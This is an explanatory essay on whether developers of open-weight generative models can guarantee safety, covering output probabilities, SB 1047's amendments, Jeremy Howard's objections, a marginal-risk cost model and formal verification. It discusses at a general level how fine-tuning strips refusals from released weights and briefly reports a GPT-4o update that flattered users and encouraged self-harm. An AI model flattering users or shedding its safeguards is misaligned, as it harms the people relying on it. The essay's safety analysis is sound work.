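# Can Open-Source AI Developers Guarantee Safety? What Would Count as Evidence for Generative Models

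## What a safety guarantee for a released model would have to say

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, video or code on request, using statistical patterns drawn from a very large collection of examples. Some developers keep their models closed, running them on their own servers and letting customers send requests. Others release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models now come from China, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

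A developer who has published a model's weights cannot take them back. Critics and legislators have nonetheless asked such developers to guarantee safety, and the demand became a public dispute in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models. A positive safety guarantee is a supported statement that a named harm will not occur, or will stay rarer than a stated bound, under named conditions. Whether anyone can give one for a model that strangers can modify depends a good deal on what the statement contains. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how the models work.

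### From a prompt to a probability

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until a special end token comes up or the response reaches a length limit. Strictly speaking, then, a model has no single answer to a prompt. It has a probability distribution over all possible answers. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, which presents a method for bounding such probabilities, write the chance of a whole response $s = t_1 t_2 \cdots t_n$ to a prompt $p$ as a product:

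$$\mu_p(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_M(t_i \mid p\, t_1 \cdots t_{i-1})$$

$P_M$ is the model's next-token probability. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 comes up once in a hundred runs on average. The chance that a prompt produces some unwanted feature is the sum of the probabilities of all responses with that feature. Users can change these probabilities with a setting called temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution before each token is drawn. Image generators also define a distribution over outputs, although most don't generate images token by token.

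Testing can easily miss a small but nonzero chance of a harmful response. Suppose a prompt draws a harmful response once in 10,000 runs on average. A tester who collects 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful ones, but a service that answers the same prompt a million times will produce about a hundred.

The probabilities come from the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model as passing its input through layers of simple processing units, with the weights being the strengths of the connections between units. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The first and largest round of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples,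 costs far less. Developers use it to make a model helpful and to make it refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can also fine-tune the model for any purpose. Each round of fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore $P_M$, so a probability calculated for the original file may not hold for an altered copy.

### What the developer keeps after release

With hosted access, every request passes through machines that the developer controls, so the developer can log requests, filter outputs, close accounts and quickly replace the model. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model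 with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI had no way to reverse those downloads. Some hosted services also let customers fine-tune the model on the provider's machines. Customers can use this to weaken the model's refusals, but the provider can still monitor them and cut off their access.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. It cannot see what people run on their own computers, and users can delete any filter that came with the download. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Asking websites to stop offering the file helps somewhat, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* treats a halt to downloads as a way to slow the spread of a model, not as a rollback. Companies that host open-weight models for others know which models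 they are running, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers could arrange some monitoring with them, though this would not cover copies on private machines. Licence terms that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce, and malicious users can ignore them.

Open source means more than open weights, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), the definition also requires "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, though not the data itself. The Allen Institute for AI has released powerful models that are fully open source. Most of the leading models that the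 press calls open source come without the training data or training pipeline, so "open-weight" is the accurate term for them. The difference affects the evidence available for a safety guarantee, because outsiders who have the data and code can investigate why a model behaves as it does and try to rebuild it. The developer has no control over copies of either kind of model.

### The six parts of a guarantee

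A safety guarantee must specify six things before anyone can check it or hold someone to it: the property the developer promises, the object that has it, the conditions of use, the threat model, the strength of the promise, and who is accountable if the guarantee fails.

Testing a model for harm requires a rule that sorts outputs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Wadhwa and colleagues call such a rule an oracle, and they concede that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. One of their oracles flags any response containing one of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A computer can apply that rule without error. For toxicity, they use a classifier, a separate program that scores text, and flag any response scoring 0.5 or more. The classifier's mistakes carry over into any bound on toxicity computed this way. In practice, the guarantee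 covers whatever the rule detects, which is easy to confuse with the harm itself.

A safety guarantee could cover a single file of weights, that file and its modified copies, or a finished product with filters around the model. Evidence about the product does not carry over to the file. Zhao (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy in December 2026 under which it tests a model planned for open release a second time with the service's protections switched off, since that is closer to what a downloader receives. Modified copies are even harder to cover, because people can keep making new ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, recommends assessing what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights by fine-tuning.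 A guarantee that includes copies therefore needs a limit on how much modification it covers.

Conditions of use include the prompts, the sampling settings, the response length and any tools the model can call, such as web search. Wadhwa and colleagues state theirs unusually clearly, and their bounds can't be interpreted without them. The bounds hold only for the weights and prompts they examined, at temperature 1, up to a maximum response length. In their experiments that maximum was 16 or 32 tokens, or about two dozen words at most. They also leave unresolved any response whose probability falls below a chosen tolerance.

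A threat model states what access, skill, data and budget the guarantee assumes an attacker has. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor. Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published tricks and off-the-shelf tools. Skilled developers work on a single machine with publicly available fine-tuning methods. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to the developer's own. These tiers are not independent, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user then only has to download. A guarantee that holds against ordinary users alone could therefore lapse within days of release.

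The strength of a guarantee is either certainty or a stated probability. Two probabilities are easy to confuse here. The first is how often the model's random draws produce the bad output, and the second is how confident we should be that the sampled prompts represent the prompts people will really use. In "below one in a million, with 95 per cent confidence", one in a million is the first and 95 per cent is the second.

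A guarantee would also have to name who is responsible if the model causes harm. An ordinary product guarantee names someone who will repair or replace the product or pay compensation, but developers publish many open-weight models under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which supply the work "as is", without warranty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm, and Casper and colleagues add that such models often pass through several hands and jurisdictions before the harm occurs. Because developers cannot recall released weights, a guarantor could offer little beyond compensation and a safer replacement that nobody has to adopt.

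### Testing and finding nothing

Developers more often report that they tested a model and found no serious problem. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how hard the testers looked. A harmful output shows that the model is at least that bad, but the worst case remains unknown if testers find nothing. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests, which feed in prompts and read the outputs, can only indicate a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour.

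A developer can lack a safety guarantee without having found that its model is dangerous. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025, with tighter security, access controls and real-time monitoring. They did so because their tests "could not rule out" that the models might help someone build a biological weapon, although the tests had not established that they would. A developer mostly cannot use access controls or monitoring once the weights are public, so the same test result ought to weigh more heavily in a decision to publish them. The UK AI Security Institute says that no method for open-weight models can yet offer hard guarantees, though several can reduce the risk, especially in combination.

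### Unwilling or unable

A model may fail to give harmful help because fine-tuning has made it likely to refuse without removing the dangerous knowledge from its weights, or because it lacks the capability altogether. An ordinary test does not distinguish between these cases. The first model is usually called "unwilling" and the second "unable", although "unwilling" describes only a tendency in the outputs, without implying that the model has a mind. DeepSeek's policy separates the two by first assessing what a model can do, then whether it is inclined to do it, and then whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

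A model's unwillingness to help with harmful requests, combined with a filter, may be enough when the model is hosted, but it is weak evidence of safety when the weights are published, because a downloader can train the refusals away. Thinking Machines, the American company that released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it does not count refusals as a durable safeguard. Its staff fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then measured what those versions could do. This is the natural way to tell whether a model is unable to help with such requests or only unwilling.

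If a model lacks a capability, unmodified copies of its weights lack it too. Tse and colleagues observe that nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. Somebody might still teach it to the model or paste the missing information into a prompt, so inability also depends on how much effort that takes. Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard survives enough fine-tuning on enough data, and their practical aim is to make harmful modification sufficiently burdensome. A guarantee based on unwillingness can reasonably cover the unmodified file or the hosted product. One based on inability might also cover modified copies, but only against people who can't or won't put in the effort to supply what the model lacks.

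### Marginal risk

Some promises are comparative and concern marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already allow. Kapoor and colleagues define it, for open models, as the increase in societal risk from intentional misuse beyond that of closed models or older technologies such as web search. The proceedings volume *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their procedure for assessing it. The steps are specifying the threat model, identifying the risks that exist without open models, identifying the defences that exist without them, providing evidence of the risk that release adds, assessing how hard that added risk is to defend against, and stating the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

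How much risk a release adds depends on the baseline. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open-weight models. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek uses two baselines, the strongest open-weight model and the leading hosted models. Under its policy, DeepSeek can release a model that falls below the open-weight baseline in a given field once the model passes the applicable safety evaluations. The baseline also moves, since each release adds to what people can already download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small increases in risk can compound into a large one, even if each looks acceptable by itself.

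### Three claims, part by part

The table takes three claims a developer might make and fills in as much of each part as the wording allows.

| Part | "This model is safe" | "This file outputs a listed string with probability below one in a million on these prompts" | "Fine-tuning this model for under 10,000 dollars adds nothing to what is already downloadable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | None named | No string from the list | No added capability, in no particular field |
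| Object | File, copies or product: unclear | One file | Every copy within the budget |
| Conditions | None | The prompts; settings and length missing | Tools and date of comparison missing |
| Threat model | None | Someone who sends these prompts and leaves the weights alone | Anyone with less than 10,000 dollars |
| Strength | Certainty, by implication | Below one in a million | Certainty ("nothing") |
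| Who answers | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |

The claim "this model is safe" is too vague to test. If a critic produces a harmful output, the developer can always reply that this was not the kind of safety intended. The developer may sincerely believe the claim, but an engineer or a court cannot use it.

Anyone with the weights can test the claim about listed strings. The test is easy if the claim covers only responses that match a listed string in full. The tester feeds the model the prompt and the string, then multiplies the probabilities of the string's tokens. (If the same text can be split into tokens in several ways, the tester adds up the probabilities of all the splits.) If the string may appear anywhere inside a longer response, the tester must account for everything that could come before it, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with length. The tester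 can sample responses instead, but it takes about three million per prompt, none containing a listed string, to support a bound of one in a million with 95 per cent confidence. The claim covers very little, since it does not apply once a prompt is reworded or a weight is altered.

The fine-tuning claim comes much closer to what worries people about open weights, but tests can only refute it. A single run costing 9,000 dollars would do so if it produced a model that beat every downloadable model on an agreed test of, say, biological knowledge. No number of failed runs would prove the claim, because the next team might have better data or a better method. The claim also needs to replace "nothing" with a margin on a named test, give a date for the comparison, and specify whether the 10,000 dollars include wages.

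Thinking Machines made a claim of this kind. After internal tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) by four outside organisations and its fine-tuning study, it concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond existing open-weight models. The property, the baseline and the inclusion of modified copies are reasonably clear. But the post doesn't specify the attacker's budget, quantify "not likely" or name anyone who would answer for a mistake. The fine-tuning also trained the models to comply rather than teaching them specialist material they lacked. The result is therefore good evidence of what Inkling could already do without its refusals, but weaker evidence of what a determined team could turn it into.

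## The argument that a model anyone can change cannot be guaranteed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), placed duties on developers of "covered models", chiefly those trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, leaving a margin for safety and allowing for "posttraining modifications".

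A capability was hazardous if someone could use it to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least 500 million dollars of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered equally costly crimes by a model acting autonomously, and other threats of comparable severity. In every case the harm had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. Posttraining modification meant almost any change, including further training, adding tools or data, removing safeguards, and combining the model with other software. The demand therefore defined hazardous capability and extended to modified copies, but it did not say how much modification a developer had to allow for.

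The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), in its analysis for a hearing on 2 April, put the determination "at the core" of developers' obligations. It also recorded Wiener's reason for the threshold, which was that the largest models of the time had used about $10^{25}$ operations, and tests suggested that they lacked hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs that much larger models might have them. The threshold was meant to trigger testing, and a model above it was not presumed dangerous.

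### From "positive safety determination" to "reasonable care"

The first important change of wording came on 16 April, when the amended text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim this exemption but no longer had to consider it. The new name sounded less like a certificate of safety, but the test was the same. The developer still had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability.

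The California Legislature's text of 5 June replaced that phrase with "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. It specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". It also introduced a limit on modification, under which a model fine-tuned with more than 25 per cent of the computing power used to train the original no longer counted as a derivative of it.

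The exemption lasted only two more weeks. In its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed abolishing it, partly because developers had to assess a model that did not yet exist. The California Chamber of Commerce had called this a catch-22, arguing that developers could not train a model without the exemption or claim the exemption without first training the model. The Chamber was wrong about the first half, since a developer without an exemption could train the model under safeguards and test it afterwards. But the committee had a point, because it is hard to predict the abilities of an untrained model.

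The committee's version kept "reasonable assurance" as the standard for a developer's safety protocol and moved the limit on fine-tuning to $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The original developer would be responsible for copies fine-tuned with less than that, which was nearly a third of the computing power that made a model "covered". According to the analysis, "It is not clear that this is possible." It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million. The comparison shows how little data it takes to change what a model tends to do, but it doesn't show that so little data could teach a model to design a weapon.

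Wiener announced the last major changes on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains that the amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, and removed the penalty of perjury. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The new wording changed more than it seems to, because it replaced aAssurance about the model with a standard for the developer's conduct. Under the California Legislature's final text, a court would have considered the quality of a developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. Developers would still have had to assess the risks of modified copies, because the bill also prohibited releasing a model if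 there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or "materially enable" a critical harm.

The bill was last amended on 22 August, then passed the Assembly on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August, according to the California Legislature's record of its versions. It reached the governor on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, the date on his letter and in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

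The veto did not settle whether developers could have met any of these standards. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

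### Howard's first argument

The best-known case that developers could not comply came from Jeremy Howard, who runs the research company Answer.AI and co-wrote an influential paper on fine-tuning language models. Howard (2024), in *Politicians can’t change math*, published on 28 June, presents it as a mathematical fact. With an unstated step filled in (the third), the argument runs as follows:

1. Releasing a model means giving people its numbers, and nobody can stop them from changing those numbers.
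2. Changing the numbers changes the model. In practice, Howard says, altering less than 0.1 per cent of them can change its behaviour completely.
3. Nobody can give an assurance about what a changed model is able to do.
4. An assurance that a released model can't be used to cause harm must cover its changed versions.
5. Therefore no developer can give such an assurance.

The first two premises are sound, at least as descriptions of what people can do with published weights. The fourth is fair too, since an assurance that lapsed as soon as someone edited the file would be of little use against a determined attacker. The third is too strong, because a developer can predict some things about a changed model without being able to predict everything it will do. If a model can barely write a grammatical sentence, its developer can be confident that an afternoon of fine-tuning on one machine won't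 give it expert knowledge of virology. Howard's 0.1 per cent concerns behaviour, and small changes to the weights are often enough to remove a refusal. Adding a capability that the model never had is different and usually much more expensive.

Howard also misdescribes the bill. He says developers had to give their assurance "even if up to 25% of the weights are changed". The 25 per cent referred to computing power, and fine-tuning with far less than that can change every weight in a model, so the real provision was harder to satisfy on this point than the one he attacks. His quotation from the bill appears to come from the marked-up text of 5 June, whose exemption the committee had moved to abolish ten days before he published. Most seriously, he omits the word "reasonable". The bill explicitly required less than certainty, so a proof that certainty is impossible does not show that developers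 could not meet its standard.

He also emphasizes the penalty of perjury, which did apply to the certificate in which a developer explained its basis for claiming the exemption. But the April and June texts excused a good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other rules.

### The model and the system around it

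Howard's second argument would hold even if nobody altered the model's weights. In *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047*, an essay of 19 June, Howard (2024) writes that nobody can "reasonably guarantee the safety of a model" before it becomes part of a system, meaning a finished product or tool with a model as one component. Howard calls this claim a mathematical necessity but doesn't derive it. It probably rests on three premises. The first is that a model by itself only turns inputs into outputs, and causes harm only through a system that supplies the instructions, data, tools and users. The second is that the same model can go into countless systems, some of them built to do harm. The third is that the developer who publishes the weights doesn't know which systems people will build. In an earlier submission on the bill, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease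 safety*, Howard had compared models to word processors, calculators and web browsers, whose makers also cannot ensure that nobody misuses them.

A fuller version of this argument appeared in March 2024, before most of the amendments, in *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). Narayanan and Kapoor start from phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. A phishing email may simply tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open a link. Only the page behind the link is malicious, and the model has no access to it. A developer who wanted a model to refuse all phishing requests would have to make it refuse to write emails. The same problem arises in biology, where most of a bioterrorist's questions would be ordinary ones about laboratory work, and in propaganda, where someone can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the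 misleading context later.

This is a strong argument against relying on refusals, and it applies to hosted models as well as released ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners. They make exceptions for sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text, where they think it makes sense to train the model to refuse because the output is harmful however it is used. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that safety measures sometimes belong in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

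The argument from context has less force when the model lacks the relevant ability altogether. Such a model cannot help with either an innocent or a malicious request, so no context is needed to tell them apart. Someone could build a dangerous system around a feeble model by adding a much stronger one, but then the stronger model would supply the dangerous ability. The final text of SB 1047 addressed this case by excluding harms from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the other software's ability to cause them.

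Narayanan and Kapoor don't think all models are equally risky, either. They recommend measuring marginal risk, and they report that, under a framework they developed with colleagues, open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection but substantial risk in the creation of nonconsensual intimate images. The first finding concerned models available by early 2024 and is weak evidence about those of 2026. But if the added risk can be low for one combination of model and harm and high for another, developers can sometimes say something useful about a model before they know which systems it will end up in.

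### The microwave test

Howard illustrates how unreasonable the bill was by comparing it to a rule for microwave ovens. The manufacturer would have to promise, under penalty of perjury, that the oven will not cause harm even if someone modifies up to 25 per cent of it. No manufacturer could sign that, so people would have to take their food to a microwaving service, much as they would have to rent AI from the few companies that run it on their own machines.

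Once the oven is in somebody's kitchen, the manufacturer cannot stop them from modifying it, and it would be harsh to hold the manufacturer responsible for everything they then do. But the promise in the analogy covers any harm at all, while SB 1047 was about mass casualties and half a billion dollars in damage. A manufacturer could easily give reasonable assurance that modifying its microwave ovens would not make it significantly easier to kill thousands of people, because a microwave is of little use for that. If the analogy used the harms named in the bill, the microwave would be an example of a product whose maker can vouch for modified copies.

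The oven comparison also fails because models can be copied. Someone who rewires an oven has one dangerous oven. Someone who retrains a model can publish the result for everyone else to use for free, so only the first attacker has to pay for the modification. A highly capable model is more like low-enriched uranium. Reactor fuel is not a weapon, but most of the work of separating the uranium for one has already been done, so a buyer who wants a weapon has less left to do. The important question for a model is likewise how much of an attacker's work its developer has already done.

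### Weak models and random numbers

SB 1047 contained a version of this reply from the beginning. Under the February text, a developer could make the positive safety determination without running its own tests for dangerous abilities if it expected its model to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than an existing model. The existing model had to be either one that already had a determination or one that was too small for the bill to cover and that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". The April text added that the new model must not have greater general capability. The developer could argue that its model was safe because it lacked dangerous abilities, and could then publish the weights.

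Benchmark scores are imperfect evidence for this. A model with lower scores could still be easier to retrain for a narrow purpose, and a small model trained on specialist data could be dangerous in one field even if it did badly on general tests, as Newsom warned. A developer taking this route should therefore compare the two models after fine-tuning as well as before. Even so, the argument shows that some assurances about a model still have value when people are free to change it.

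Howard's first argument would also apply to a file of random numbers, arranged in the right format to serve as a model's weights. A model with these weights produces gibberish. But training normally starts from random numbers, so somebody with enough data, chips and money could turn the file into an extremely dangerous model. If a developer's promise has to cover every possible modification, nobody can guarantee that even this file is safe. A promise that fails for every file can't help anyone decide which files to release, so a meaningful promise has to cover only attackers with a limited budget.

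Limiting the attacker's budget is still not enough. An attacker could delete the contents of the random file and paste in the weights of a dangerous model available elsewhere. This is technically a modification, and it fits within almost any budget, but the random file made no difference because the attacker already had access to the dangerous model. So the promise also needs to compare what the attacker could do with and without the file.

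### The attacker's cheapest route

This can be put in a formula. Choose a harm of a definite size, a date, and the chance of success an attacker would want. Let $C_0$ be the cost of the cheapest way to cause that harm using everything available on that date except the model in question, $M$. Cost includes wages, equipment and time as well as computing power. If the developer now publishes $M$, the cheapest way costs

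$$C_M = \min(C_0,\; F + R)$$

where $F$ is the cost of modifying the model and $R$ is the cost of everything else the attacker needs when using it. The attacker chooses the modification that makes the sum as small as possible. $C_M$ can never exceed $C_0$, because the attacker is free to ignore the model. The difference, $C_0 - C_M$, is what the release saves the attacker. Anyone whose budget is at least $C_M$ but less than $C_0$ could not have afforded the attack before and now can.

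A developer could then promise that the release will not enable anyone with a budget of up to $B$ to cause the harm if they could not already do so. The promise is true if $C_M$ is greater than $B$, or if the release saves the attacker nothing. It holds for the random file at any budget, because training that file into something useful costs as much as starting from scratch.

The following figures and all three models are invented. The harm is an attack that would cost 20 million dollars without them.

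| Millions of dollars (invented) | Tiny model | Mid-range model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest route without the model, $C_0$ | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Modifying the model, $F$ | 15 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Everything else, $R$ | 8 | 16 | 3 |
| Route through the model, $F + R$ | 23 | 18 | 3.01 |
| Cheapest route after release, $C_M$ | 20 | 18 | 3.01 |
| Saving to the attacker | 0 | 2 | 16.99 |
| Budgets that newly suffice | None | 18 to under 20 | 3.01 to under 20 |

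The tiny model needs so much retraining that an attacker would do better to ignore it. The mid-range model saves a well-funded attacker 10 per cent, and the frontier model saves 85 per cent, mostly by replacing experts the attacker would otherwise have to hire. With a budget limit of 5 million dollars, only the developers of the tiny and mid-range models could truthfully make the promise. They also have some room for error. The mid-range developer's promise would be false only if an attack using its model actually cost 5 million dollars or less, which is little more than a quarter of the estimate.

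The choice of budget matters. At 25 million dollars, the mid-range developer's promise fails as well, because attackers with 18 or 19 million can now afford the attack. The 25 per cent rule of 5 June came close to setting a limit of this size. By then the bill covered only models trained with more than 100 million dollars of computing power, so the rule allowed for over 25 million dollars of fine-tuning. A better objection to the bill than Howard's is that the Legislature limited the modification a developer had to answer for, but set the limit so high that only a model with very little to offer an attacker could clearly meet it.

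Now suppose that the frontier developer adds a safeguard that makes the model a hundred times more expensive to modify, raising $F$ from 10,000 dollars to 1 million. The cheapest route rises only from 3.01 million to 4 million, because most of the cost lies in other steps. The safeguard would still matter if another downloadable model already offered a route costing 4 million. $C_0$ would then be 4 million, and the release would save the attacker nothing, compared with 990,000 dollars without the safeguard. The developer could truthfully make the comparative promise that its release adds no risk, but the total danger could still be very high, since anyone with 4 million dollars could carry out the attack.

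Phishing shows why the calculation has to include the size of the harm. A model saves an attacker almost no work on a single email, which anyone can write in a few minutes, but it could save an enormous amount on a million emails, each tailored to its recipient. A developer who based the calculation on a single email would make the model look harmless.

Calvin makes much the same comparison in legal terms. If a bad actor modified a safe model into a dangerous one, but could have made a dangerous model from scratch just as easily, the original developer would not have "caused" or "materially enabled" the harm. He says ordinary tort law already worked this way, and the August amendments only made it explicit. The final text did not define how much help was material, so courts would have had to decide whether a saving of 10 per cent was enough.

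### What is still impossible

No developer can promise that a released model will never contribute to any harm, whatever people do to it. Howard is right about that, but the same is true of a word processor or a file of random numbers, so it gives no reason to treat one release differently from another. For a severe harm and a limited budget, the developer of a weak enough model can still give reasonable assurance that covers modified copies. Howard is therefore wrong to conclude that developers can give no assurance about released models and that the public must choose between assurance and wide access.

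A weaker version of the claim holds, and it applies to the models that worry people most. To make the promise for a highly capable model, the developer has to show that *every* route through it costs more than the budget, including routes nobody has thought of yet. Testing cannot establish this, though it can reveal a route that breaks the promise. The cost can also fall after release as fine-tuning methods improve, and the developer cannot then withdraw the model. A guarantee is not mathematically impossible, since someone could in principle find a convincing argument that even the cheapest route is expensive. But the more useful a model is to an attacker before anyone modifies it, the harder that argument is to make. If removing a frontier model's refusals is enough to bring the cost of an attack down to 3 million dollars, a promise with a budget of 5 million is false.

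## Proofs and statistical bounds for a model that stays unchanged

A developer can't foresee everything people will do to a model after they download it, but many users never change the weights, so guarantees about the model as published would still be useful to them. Formal verification, which proves properties of programs by deduction, has long been used in railways, aviation and spacecraft. Statistical methods give weaker bounds, based on samples. Researchers have used both to produce certificates for language models, but only for very narrow properties.

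### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan of this kind is called "guaranteed safe AI". Its supporters, who set it out in 2024, want high-stakes AI systems to have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which outsiders can check, that the system's proposed actions meet the specification according to the world model. In a system that runs a power grid, the world model would describe how current responds to each switch, the specification might forbid overloading a line, and the verifier would block any command it could not prove safe.

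The framework allows for guarantees of different strengths, because each component can be more or less rigorous. For the strongest guarantee, the verifier proves that the forbidden outcome cannot happen in the world model. For a weaker one, it proves an upper bound on the outcome's probability, and for an even weaker one, it only estimates that probability from tests. A guarantee can also run for a limited period, after which the system shuts down or hands over to a simpler backup unless the verifier approves the system again.

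In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool and likes formal verification, argues that the plan shifts the problem without solving it, because somebody would still have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent their time asking directly what could go wrong. For example, engineers on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, formally verified that the landing software would not fail because of bugs in its design. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

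Supporters reply that a world model can be vague and still be useful, as long as it is never wrong. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part that melts at 60 degrees won't melt. They would also monitor the system and switch to the backup when measurements depart from the model. This is a good answer for machinery that engineers understand well, but it is much less convincing for harms that depend on human decisions, since nobody has a mathematical description, even a cautious one, of what readers will do with a chatbot's answers. Some supporters accept this and consider the approach unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety in it.

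The sharpest dispute is about biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed formal proofs for DNA synthesis machines, so that a rogue AI could not use one to make something dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds took them to mean that the machine must verify that its DNA is safe for humans, and says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics note that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which was far simpler than a human cell. One supporter has proposed an easier check of whether any protein encoded by the DNA could let a virus into a human cell, though this would also block some useful gene therapies. Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic judgement of which DNA is safe. Their machine would make only sequences from an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. This sounds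 achievable, but the proof would show only that the machine keeps to the list, and the board would still have to judge correctly which sequences are safe.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also store those weights with limited precision, so a proof that treats them as exact numbers may not apply to the real model. Supporters answer that they never meant to prove anything about the weights. They say the model can remain opaque because a separate gatekeeper lets through only outputs that come with a valid proof. AI systems have become much better at finding formal proofs since this debate began, which makes the verifier easier to build but helps less with the world model and the specification.

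The gatekeeper reply is much weaker for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the gatekeeper. The guarantee applies to the finished system, not to the model file. It could still hold if the gatekeeper sat somewhere the attacker couldn't reach, such as inside the DNA synthesiser or the grid's control room. It would then work against every model, including ones that don't exist yet. But the guarantee would come from the synthesiser's manufacturer, and the model's developer still couldn't offer one.

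### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about the limits of computation, as a reason why nobody could ever prove an AI model safe. According to the theorem, no single procedure can take any program whatsoever and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property. (The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none do.)

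No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "boom". If someone had such a procedure, they could take any program, silence its output, and add an instruction at the end to print "boom". The new program would print the word if and only if the original program eventually finished, so the procedure could also determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

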